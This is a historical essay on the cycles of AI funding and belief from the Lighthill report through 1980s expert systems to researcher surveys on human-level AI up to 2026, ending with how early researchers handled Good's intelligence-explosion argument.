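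The AI researchers at Edinburgh were also quarrelling. Gregory and Longuet-Higgins had moved there from Cambridge in 1967 to work with Michie. After Gregory left in 1970, the others argued about who should take over his administrative work and who should have access to the computers. According to Bushell, the dispute became so serious that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, says the AI researchers' publicity, and their freedom to do research while others taught, had made them unpopular with other departments.

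One of the people Lighthill consulted was the physicist Alan Cook, who was about to leave Edinburgh for Cambridge. Agar suggests Cook's briefing could have been particularly frank. Lighthill later blamed the difficulties at Edinburgh for the departures of both Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, which shows he knew about the quarrel and thought it mattered.

The quarrel and the price of computers help explain why the council wanted an outside opinion in 1971, and Lighthill's views on useful research explain which work he condemned. The missed promises made his conclusion easier to accept and left AI's defenders with an embarrassing record to explain. If the predictions had been more modest, Lighthill would probably still have given basic AI research a hostile review, but its defenders could have answered it more easily.

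Lam offers one explanation for why a single lay opinion carried so much weight. He had sat on a government research board and a jury in the same period, and noticed that members of both had no firm view until somebody expressed one strongly. The group then formed around that view. He thought the report tipped the scientific establishment against AI in the same way, when it would otherwise have gone on making somewhat random decisions. The effect was strongest on "the great majority who had not read it", and was greater than the text justified. These people could hardly have weighed the combinatorial explosion or the case for a bridge, but they knew that an eminent mathematician had looked into AI and been unimpressed.

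### What was lost and what came back

The loss of funding for basic AI research that Bushell describes came quickly, but he gives no figure for it. Nor does the introduction to the online edition of the council's volume, which describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the British academic establishment, including the council, that lasted almost a decade. (Whether the report also affected American funding is a separate question.)

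Lighthill approved of work on automation and on models of the mind, and AI research as a whole continued on a smaller scale. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974, where he worked on computer vision. Bushell credits Longuet-Higgins's algorithms with laying the groundwork for much of today's image recognition. Britain's AI society, the AISB, also became an independent learned society in 1974, according to Alonso's history of it, and kept "artificial intelligence" in its name.

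The official reassessment came in 1982. That September the council, now called the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" and accepted its findings, which became part of the Alvey programme, a national effort in computing research. In October Needham, who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a report on British AI. Agar notes that they recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

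Lam attributes the comeback mainly to Japan's Fifth Generation programme. If he is right, the British government resumed funding because a competitor had made a large, public bet on AI, not because researchers had kept their old promises. A field can therefore regain funding before its forecasts become more reliable. McCarthy warned that parts of the Japanese plan for 1992 needed conceptual advances "that couldn't be scheduled with any amount of money". He estimated that human-level performance in every domain would take between 5 and 500 years.

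Lighthill did not accept that the revival had proved him wrong. In November 1982 he wrote to John Kingman, the council's chairman, that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie moved "to the sidelines". His account leaves out some of the harm. Bushell thinks the controversy probably hastened Longuet-Higgins's departure, and Michie was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty.

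A 1986 magazine interview with Lighthill was titled "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast". He had a fair case by then, because the knowledge-based systems that Britain was funding succeeded, where they did, by using detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject. He had recommended this approach in 1972 and had praised Dendral, an American program that used it to work out chemical structures. Even so, by 1990 Lam was asking whether Britain and Japan were again spending too much on AI that was far from practical use.

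## Funding, membership and publication counts, 1966 to 2010

Haigh looked for signs that AI shrank between about 1974 and 1980 and found that it grew. Many histories of AI describe those years as a winter that began with Lighthill's report and spread to the United States. If failed predictions about timing had discredited the whole field by then, it should have shrunk.

### A growing field in the 1970s

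Haigh's main evidence in Communications of the ACM is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership grew by about 19 per cent a year before Lighthill's report and about 23 per cent a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

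Haigh's other series comes from Google's Ngram Viewer, which tracks how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English-language texts. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily until 1980. The stall happened during what people usually call AI's golden age, and it began before the ten-year deadline in Simon and Newell's chess prediction had passed.

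Teaching grew as well. In 1968 the ACM's model curriculum offered AI only as an advanced elective, and suggested that lecturers might simply survey what researchers had achieved. Haigh found seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977.

These figures rule out a general departure from the field, but they have limits. Students could join SIGART out of curiosity, and there were far more of them than before. American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 a decade earlier. The Ngram Viewer counts books attacking AI the same way as textbooks, and several such attacks appeared in these years. Neither series measures funding or whether people thought machines would ever match human intelligence.

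The counts are also compatible with real hardship at a few famous laboratories, which Haigh thinks occurred. ARPA had only ever given big contracts to a handful of places. The people who worked there were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so later histories described their bad years as the whole field's.

### What the leading laboratories lost

It is hard to establish how bad those years were because the sources disagree. Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, remembered researchers having their two-million-dollar-a-year contracts "cut to almost nothing". *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, concludes instead that the flow of DARPA's AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", although the agency asked for more interim reports and more tangible results.

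Neither source gives yearly budgets for the laboratories. The Council relied mostly on published accounts and interviews and made little use of agency records. Both versions could be true if DARPA ended some contracts and replaced them with ones with stricter conditions.

Robotics did lose funding. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built the robot Shakey, suffered because it had committed so heavily to robotics. Lighthill's report may have contributed. According to the National Research Council, the report led the Department of Defense to set up a panel on DARPA's AI programme, and the panel, which included some leading AI researchers, raised some of the same questions. But Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the British report "didn't affect this country".

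The best-documented loss is ARPA's speech programme. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, then head of ARPA's computing office, set out to build a system that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a committee led by Pierce, ALPAC's former chairman. Roberts recalled Pierce saying it would be impossible to make a computer understand human speech.

Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers proposed a more modest target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts planned five more years of work after that. After the first five years, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test the systems. Some of DARPA's managers decided the programme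 had failed, and the agency cancelled the second five years.

J. C. R. Licklider, the computing office's first director, thought the project had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced a conspicuously good device. Ron Ohlander of DARPA said on the 1984 panel published by McDermott and colleagues that he thought managers had sacrificed the speech work to newer projects, while "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact". He had not been at the agency then and was repeating what others had told him.

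If Licklider was right, the researchers set a modest target, met it on time and lost their funding anyway. Their possibility claim was also correct. One program from the project, DRAGON, used statistics to recognise continuous speech, and its creators later founded Dragon Systems. In 1997 the company began selling dictation software for personal computers, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA had returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984, and this time its managers agreed the tests with the researchers beforehand.

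### Laws on military research

The law Haigh cites to explain the American cuts dates from 19 November 1969, not 1973 as he writes. Section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the Department of Defense from using that year's funds for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". People usually call it the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield.

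Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to find out how the department had applied the rule. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* describes a confused process in which the department gave its reviewers no criteria and senior officials often reversed their juniors' decisions. The Navy dropped a 14-year project on preventing tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects.

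The Army, Navy and Air Force together disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. Of these, 220 were due to receive a total of $8.8 million in fiscal year 1970, about 2 per cent of the research budget. GAO pointed out that the full loss was larger, since many of the projects would probably have received further support.

ARPA disqualified no projects. It even passed one, expected to cost nearly $9.6 million, to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists, which GAO thought might belong with a civilian agency. ARPA's director told a congressional committee that the agency had turned towards military work before the law existed. He and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968, soon after they arrived. The ten-year deadline in Simon and Newell's chess prediction passed in November 1967, but that looks like a coincidence, because the review covered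 all of ARPA's research and the director said he did it because he wanted to do more for the armed services.

Congress relaxed the strict wording in 1970. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that the House of Representatives had voted in May to drop the restriction, while Mansfield hoped to restore it. Meanwhile, the department had gone further than the law required, using the test to stop some projects that still had money from earlier years. The compromise in *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only that a project have "a potential relationship" to a military function in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. The law also called for more government support of basic science, with a larger share going through the National Science Foundation.

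Almost any AI project could pass the softer test. Congress made that test a permanent part of the code in 1988, according to the legislative notes in Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016), and DARPA spent $187 million on AI that year. So the wording of the law cannot explain much of a slump that supposedly began in 1974.

The law's indirect effects are harder to dismiss. GAO conducted its review within months of the law and could not count proposals that researchers never submitted. The National Research Council writes that the amendment quickly reduced some military support for basic research and pushed much of the rest towards applications. Roberts had also given AI its own line in ARPA's budget, so he and his successors had to defend it in public. Managers in that position want deliverables, so the new rules probably led researchers to promise more results by particular dates and increased the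 number of deadlines they could miss.

### Expert systems and the Japanese challenge

Money returned to AI in the early 1980s because one product, an expert system called XCON, worked. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built it to turn customers' orders for DEC's computers into manufacturing instructions, and its first version had 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. Other companies wanted the same, and Peter Hart, who had worked on SRI's robot before starting an expert systems company, remembered new firms forming at "what seemed like one a week". MIT alone produced two companies that sold expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

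Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, also wanted government money, and he used Japan's Fifth Generation project to argue for it. Japan announced the project in 1981 at a conference in Tokyo, where Feigenbaum spoke, praised the plan and called for more international collaboration. Garvey writes that as soon as Feigenbaum was home, he began travelling to computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan meant to become "the dominant industrial power in the world" and that a large American programme was essential to national defence.

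Garvey considers the threat largely imaginary, since the Japanese plan included no commercial products. At the time, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected that American AI leaders had said 25 years earlier that Japan's supposedly new ambitions were close to being realised. Besides the American projects, Britain still put about $500 million into the Alvey programme, and Europe put $1.5 billion over five years into ESPRIT, an information technology research programme.

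| Project | Money | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan, announced 1981) | $500 million over ten years | New computers, and AI software for the society of the 1990s | Japan did not take over the computer industry, and American computer scientists called the project a failure |
| Strategic Computing (United States, 1983) | $1 billion planned over ten years | A driverless vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy | DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987; speech recognition progressed well |
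| Cyc (United States, 1983) | More than $500 million, from a consortium of companies | An encyclopaedia's worth of everyday knowledge, after which the program would learn the rest by reading | Cyc grew to 30 million rules but did not achieve Lenat's larger aim |

Doug Lenat, who led Cyc, estimated that entering its knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. He was forecasting effort rather than a date, and his estimate had the same weakness as Dostert's hundred rule-tags. It also depended on the kind of encyclopaedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed in 1960.

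Strategic Computing took a similar risk, but with deadlines. According to Haigh, DARPA sold it to Congress on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. The National Research Council contrasts it with the Apollo programme, which was mainly engineering based on established science. Strategic Computing's goals required fundamental advances, and DARPA could not know when those would come.

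### The panel of 1984

Researchers at the 1984 American AI conference were well funded but uneasy. A DARPA official had told Schank that the agency had more money than there were researchers to spend it on. Drew McDermott described to the panel a worst case "five years from now", but added that he did not think it, or even a milder version, very likely.

The speakers disagreed about whether the field would lose funding if people were disappointed with it. Schank thought the danger came from big companies that had set up AI groups with hardly any trained staff. He predicted that when those groups failed to produce results, company presidents would complain to top Defense Department officials. He considered the opinions of the press and the public irrelevant.

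John McDermott, XCON's designer, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against research. They might overestimate what AI could do, think a day's training was enough to build a system, expect every project to succeed, or suppose that a successful program never made mistakes. In each case, he argued, they would become better informed. His own customers were cautious, and he often proposed more ambitious systems than they did. A member of the audience replied that plenty of companies were sending people to tutorials and did have high expectations. Another, from a large company with an AI group of four, said his firm wanted only small improvements.

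Ohlander was nearly as optimistic. He expected a "shakeout" among makers of AI machines and expert systems, but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. He put the chance of another cut like the one to speech research at "nil".

Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, writes that everything in Drew McDermott's scenario had happened by 1989. This is too strong. DARPA had abandoned the driverless vehicle and many start-ups had failed, but the Fifth Generation project still had several years to run. The scenario also had nobody able to get money for anything connected with AI, and the American government's spending was higher than ever in the last year for which the National Research Council gives figures:

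| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal funding for AI research | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Basic research only | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| DARPA's basic research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell by 18 per cent in 1988, but civilian agencies made up the difference. The series ends there. For the 1990s the Council gives only a narrower figure, DARPA's budget for information sciences. That budget, which included the agency's basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. The Council warns that the division between basic and applied research is somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence.

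### Missed milestones and costly upkeep

Several failures contributed to the bust, and only some involved dates. Strategic Computing fits the standard account most closely. Its contractors had trouble meeting prominent milestones, either because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into larger systems. Reagan-era budget cuts added to the pressure. DARPA then turned to high-performance computing for problems such as weather modelling. The programme's historians, quoted by Haigh, write that DARPA's leaders chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet".

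DARPA was still embarrassed by the programme after it ended. It had commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the programme's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), but later withdrew its support. They explain that a new office director thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. They also found that even veterans of the programme disagreed about its goals and achievements, so it is difficult to say exactly which targets it missed.

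Expert systems failed in another way. Their makers had delivered them, and many did their jobs, but they were brittle. A small change in knowledge or working practice could make one obsolete, and customers who had bought them to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain them. DEC could afford this. Even if each of its 59 maintenance staff cost $150,000 a year, which is a generous guess, the total would have been about $9 million, far less than the $40 million the company said it was saving. A smaller firm with a smaller problem might need several specialists and save less than their salaries.

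John McDermott had considered that customers might underestimate the skill they would need, and had trusted managers to understand the risk. He was wrong about this. Customers became better informed, as he predicted, but they learned that the software was not worth the cost to them.

Overselling still played a part. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions, and the name "expert system" implied as much. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus wrote in 1986 that it seemed unfair to blame managers for failing to sell a product "that did not perform as promised". Their complaint was about the products' performance, and they could have made it even if no promoter had named a date.

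The companies that sold Lisp workstations had trouble because ordinary workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, improved so quickly that few customers needed a special machine.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as ideas that many people thought impractical, and start-ups with university connections sold both. Database companies such as Oracle became enormous because their customers could use the product, while most buyers of expert systems struggled to build the skills they needed.

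A boom can also collapse without any broken promise. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, model the market for a technology with three linked quantities:

- rate of change of supply = *b* × investment − *d* × supply
- rate of change of demand = *r* × demand × (1 − demand/*u*) − *a* × supply × demand
- rate of change of investment = *a* × supply × demand − *c* × investment

Here *u* is the most demand the market can hold, and the other letters are constants. Investment raises supply after a delay. Supply then uses up demand, which removes the reason to invest, and all three fall until demand recovers. Too much investment makes the market swing up and down. When Roman and Bertolotti link many technologies in a network, the swings can become chaotic.

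No term in these equations represents a forecast or a deadline. Roman and Bertolotti compared the model's booms and busts with sales of digital collectibles rather than with AI budgets, so the model does not test what happened in the 1980s. The promoters may still be the reason investment was too high to begin with, and Roman and Bertolotti warn that a market that keeps expanding can create an impression of boundless potential.

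### Mentions, prizes and patents after the boom

At its peak in the late 1980s, the phrase "expert systems" was as common in print as "artificial intelligence". Use of both then fell steeply, and by 2010 writers were mentioning AI less than a third as often as at the peak, as Haigh shows in Communications of the ACM. Part of this fall was in the use of the term rather than in the amount of research. Neural network researchers had been calling their subject "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" because the AI textbooks of the time left it out. The count therefore barely includes the research that revived AI after 2010.

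The absence of AI researchers from the Turing Awards between 1995 and 2010 is weaker evidence than it seems. The four founders had all won by 1975, and the next awards for AI went to Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy in 1994. That earlier 19-year gap covered both SIGART's growth in the 1970s and the whole boom of the 1980s. Haigh attributes it mainly to the rise of theoretical computer science. Awards also come years after the research they honour, so a gap in the late 1990s may reflect what committees thought of work from the 1980s. The end date also depends on how AI is defined, because the 2010 winner, Leslie Valiant, received the award partly for his theory of how machines can learn from examples.

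Patents moved in the opposite direction. Garvey places AI's lowest point in 1996, when Kasparov beat Deep Blue. That year the United States issued more than 900 AI-related patents, up from about 100 in 1985. Changes in the rules on patenting algorithms explain some of the increase, and a patent does not prove that anyone uses the invention. But companies were building AI methods into larger products, where customers did not notice them, and a 1997 estimate put the number of stand-alone expert systems in use at more than 12,000.

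Most of these figures describe the United States, and the counts of printed mentions cover only English-language texts. Haigh cites research showing that in South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Even in Britain the decline was uneven. Haigh studied computer science at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s and remembers a degree specialisation in AI, four AI lecturers and a group of funded doctoral students. If missed dates had discredited AI in general, one would expect more even damage. A collapse in one American market and the government programmes around it fits the pattern better.

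### The money that promises raised

Bold promises may have damaged AI's credibility, but they also helped fund the field. It had few commercial products in its first decades, and Haigh thinks its health depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was "just around the corner". If researchers had been more cautious, the field might never have made the gains it stood to lose in a bust.

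Garvey traces this pattern back to Simon and Newell, and credits their 1957 predictions with persuading the new agency ARPA to start funding AI. That part of his case is weak. ARPA's computing office did not open until 1962, and Licklider justified AI there as a key to better military command and control. Some of the earliest support did not depend on grand forecasts. McCarthy and Minsky's project at MIT began with a verbal agreement that gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch in return for helping to supervise graduate students.

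The evidence is better for the 1980s. Feigenbaum later said that his book had "definitely helped sell" Strategic Computing, particularly to congressional staff. He sold it by warning of a threat from Japan, which persuaded people who might have been tired of promises about machines. Someone at a conference on the programme called it a success because "We've got the money," before there were any results to judge.

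Simple arithmetic supports him. Federal funding for AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. If a crash had then cut it in half, the remaining $137 million would still have been more than the field had before the boom. (This is an illustration, since nobody has published a matching total for the following years.)

About 60 per cent of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. Much of the new money therefore paid for demonstrations to a timetable, and it tied AI's reputation to a vehicle that did not drive well enough. Meanwhile, Schank complained that fewer and fewer people were working on the hard scientific problems.

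The sponsors may still have got their money's worth. During the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, the American military used an AI program called DART to plan the movement of troops and equipment. DART was not one of the three applications DARPA had chosen for Strategic Computing in 1983, but a former director of ARPA reportedly said that it alone had justified everything the agency had ever spent on AI.

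## What researchers said and believed after the setbacks

Budgets and membership lists show whether people kept working in AI, but not what they believed. A researcher could build useful expert systems while doubting that machines would ever match people, or could believe they would and leave the subject out of a grant application. Anonymous polls are the best way to find out what researchers believed, but hardly anyone ran them for most of AI's history.

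### Michie's poll of 1972

The earliest known poll dates from 1972, after ALPAC's report and the missed chess deadline but before the publication of Lighthill's survey. In the poll, reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. He probably did, since an archival study, *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), found that he had used the same questions at a conference he organised in June 1972.

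Michie printed the results only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, read five figures from it: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label these as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so the figures are more likely to be numbers of people. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, wrote that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet proved wrong. That fits this reading, since 44 of the 62 people, or 71 per cent, would have answered fifty years or more.

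If the figures are numbers of people, the median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Only one person expected human-level machines within ten years, although Life had quoted Minsky two years earlier as expecting such a machine in three to eight years. Grace points out that the group does not seem especially optimistic. Most of these researchers had evidently never believed the founders' boldest predictions, or had given them up by 1972.

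The poll gives much less information about whether respondents thought the goal was possible. The graph has no point for "never", so the 25 people at "more than fifty" could include some who thought the goal was unreachable.

In his article, Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for machine translation, and blamed their assumption that a machine need not understand what it translates. He concluded that translation programs would need a great deal of knowledge. He thought primitive working models of a general system were "not very far off", but declined to say how long it would take to bring them near human level. Similarly, McCarthy still wanted a program with all the intellectual abilities of a person in 1974, but said nobody could estimate when it would come because it almost certainly needed conceptual breakthroughs.

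### The Dartmouth anniversary poll

Grace could find no other poll of researchers about human-level AI for the next three decades. That period included the years after Lighthill's report and after the crash of the late 1980s, when the answers would have been most useful.

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the original workshop. The audience voted on multiple-choice questions, including one about the earliest date at which machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who voted on it, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never".

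In 1972, 40 per cent of respondents put human-level machines more than fifty years away. In 2006, 81 per cent either did so or said they would never come. This may not show a collapse of belief in the possibility, because the 2006 voters were a different kind of group. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports two cautions from Muehlhauser: many of them were probably college students, and some may have taken the survey's phrase "every other aspect" to include consciousness.

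Another vote from the same day, on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, supports the second caution. Only 15 of 110 voters, or 14 per cent, said never. Even if the 13 people missing from that vote had all said never, the share would have been 23 per cent. So a good part of the audience seems to have rejected the phrase "every other aspect" while accepting that a machine could simulate human thought. McCarthy, who was there, said human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056.

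### Surveys since 2012

Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, is the first to offer "never" as an answer to a carefully worded question. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field.

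The median respondent gave even odds by 2040. Only 4 per cent said the chance would never reach 50 per cent, and 16.5 per cent said it would never reach 90. The 29 highly cited authors who replied were a little more cautious, giving even odds by 2050.

These figures could overstate support for the possibility claim, because people who considered the question silly may not have answered it. Seventy-one of the most cited authors did not reply, and neither did nine in ten of the Greek members. About 18 per cent of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in a list of research approaches, yet only two people said that the chance of success would never reach 10 per cent. Some respondents must have been careless, or read the first statement in a way the survey's designers did not intend.

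Later surveys show that the wording of a question strongly affects the date researchers give. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2023, AI researchers put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047 at 50%. That date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given in 2022. When asked about the full automation of labour, they gave 2116. A machine that does every task better than people can presumably do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile.

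Small movements between surveys mean little for the same reason. *Forecasting AI Progress* repeated the question to some of the researchers who had answered a 2016 survey. The date by which they gave even odds moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few people answered both times that the change could be due to chance. Meanwhile, forecasts for several nearer milestones moved earlier.

The most recent detailed survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The question defined AGI strictly, as a system on general sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median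 expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Someone who held both median views would put the unconditional chance at 50 per cent by roughly 2057. The remaining 20 per cent covers impossibility, but also arrival after 2100, systems that cost too much, and a panel that cannot agree.

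| Poll | Who answered | What the machine must do | Middle answer | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Show intelligence at adult human level | 50 years (2022) | Not on the graph |
| Dartmouth, 2006 | 123 people at a conference, many probably students | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 people invited | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | 4% |
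| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Panel of experts from several fields | Beat top professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | At most 20% |

These rows can't show a trend, because each records different people answering a different question. They do make it unlikely that most researchers ever concluded from the missed dates that human-level AI was impossible. The one large "never" vote came from the least expert audience, in response to the most demanding wording.

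Experts who have learned caution can also underestimate progress. The 2026 panel forecast the length of the software tasks that the best AI model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert needs to do them. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the research group METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the median forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

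Doubt about current methods is also common, and it is easy to mistake for doubt about AGI itself. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that AAAI, the leading professional society for AI, surveyed 475 researchers in early 2025, and 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to achieve AGI.

### Avoiding the name

Researchers' willingness to talk about human-level AI seems to have fallen much further than their belief in it. In 2005 the New York Times reported that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like wild dreamers. Two years later the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's ran an article headlined *AI: It's OK Again!*, which implies that its readers knew AI had been out of favor.

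Journalists held the old expectations against the field. In *It's a no-brainer*, a newspaper article on the 2006 anniversary, Bradbury joked that robot butlers should have been opening the champagne and asked why researchers had not yet created anything "worthy of the name".

Nilsson, who had led the AI laboratory at SRI, made the clearest complaint from inside the field. In his history of AI, he wrote that a concern for respectability had held some researchers back. They remembered when critics had mocked AI as showy, and they did not want to risk the standing they had since gained, so they worked on programs that assist people instead of pursuing human-level intelligence. If he was right, past exaggeration kept some researchers from talking about human-level AI even though they may still have believed it was possible.

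Changes of name are weaker evidence because they can have other explanations. Neural network researchers preferred the name "machine learning", but it also described their work well. The University of Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence became part of a School of Informatics in 1998, but the same merger included computer science, whose name was not an embarrassment.

Successful work also stopped being counted as AI even when no one was hiding it. According to *NLP Meets the World*, Hendler believed that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which industry was using, and moved to topics where they had made less progress. The paper suggests that something similar happened to spam filters and early search engines. If only unsolved problems are called AI, outsiders will think the field is failing, whether or not anyone has missed a predicted date.

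By the early 2000s "AI" covered so much specialised work that people who wanted to build a general intelligence needed another term. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on military technology. The term spread after Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as the title of a book published in 2007. Müller and Bostrom describe the people who used it as a small minority who thought it was time to work directly on the old aim of general intelligence.

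Müller and Bostrom kept the terms "AGI" and "artificial intelligence" out of their questionnaire because they would associate it with particular groups or opinions. They also avoided "human-level intelligence", which they said "generates resistance". Yet the highly cited authors who replied gave a 50% chance that a machine able to do most human professions would exist by 2050. These respondents were apparently more comfortable with the forecast than they might have been with the terms usually used for such a machine.

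Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, recalls how much proof such forecasts once needed. A 2016 post took 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had a better than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. Three years earlier, in a private survey of highly cited authors, the median respondent had given a 10 per cent chance by 2024. The definitions differ and only 29 of those authors replied, but some experts were bolder in a survey than an outsider felt able to be in public without a long defence. Toner thinks the term "AGI" now confuses more than it clarifies, since experts use it so differently.

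The label "artificial intelligence" has since come back into fashion. Companies now apply it to language models, which they probably wouldn't do if it still put customers off. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh objects to this branding because he thinks it leads customers to expect too much.

Most of the recollections come from a few elite laboratories. Nilsson worked at SRI and Stanford, Moravec at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and Schank at Yale. Powell adds that insiders wrote the earliest histories of AI and tended to celebrate its pioneers. Researchers at these laboratories had made the best-known promises and depended on the largest sponsors, so they had more reason than most to be careful about what they said. A lecturer at an ordinary university who had promised nothing may never have felt the need to be so careful.

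### Good's argument after 1965

Good's argument that intelligent machines would design even better ones did not depend on any date, so the missed deadlines were no reason to reject it, but researchers still neglected it.

Good's paper did have early readers. In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Michie first used his questions there. He had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and he put Good's paper on the reading list. Powell found that the group identified a long list of dangers, including losing control of systems too complex to understand, computer aids for "political megalomaniacs", and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

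After making the list, the group put off acting on it. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate", and they all signed a conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. The earliest of Good's own dates was 1978, so none had passed yet. The objection was that the danger was too far off, even though outsiders accused the field of expecting everything too soon.

Powell considers the objection disingenuous. She argues that McCarthy was happy to speculate when the speculation was hopeful, since he expected AI itself to help people choose better policies. In April 1971, Michie had planned a meeting about "possible threats to man". By the time it took place, he knew that Lighthill's report would endanger his funding, and the agenda had grown to include benefits. Powell suggests that the threat to his funding may have influenced the change in agenda. If so, the missed promises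 indirectly affected how researchers handled Good's argument, by making it risky for a laboratory with few supporters to publicize the dangers of its own work.

(A history by the philosopher Margaret Boden says that McCarthy refused to attend. Powell's documents show that he was there as an expert speaker, which is a reminder of how unreliable the field's received stories can be.)

Michie tried to continue, asking for £4,000 for a two-year study and planning further conferences for 1974, 1975 and 1976, but he could not find enough money or participants. His poll suggests that this was not because everyone found the worry ridiculous. Among those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

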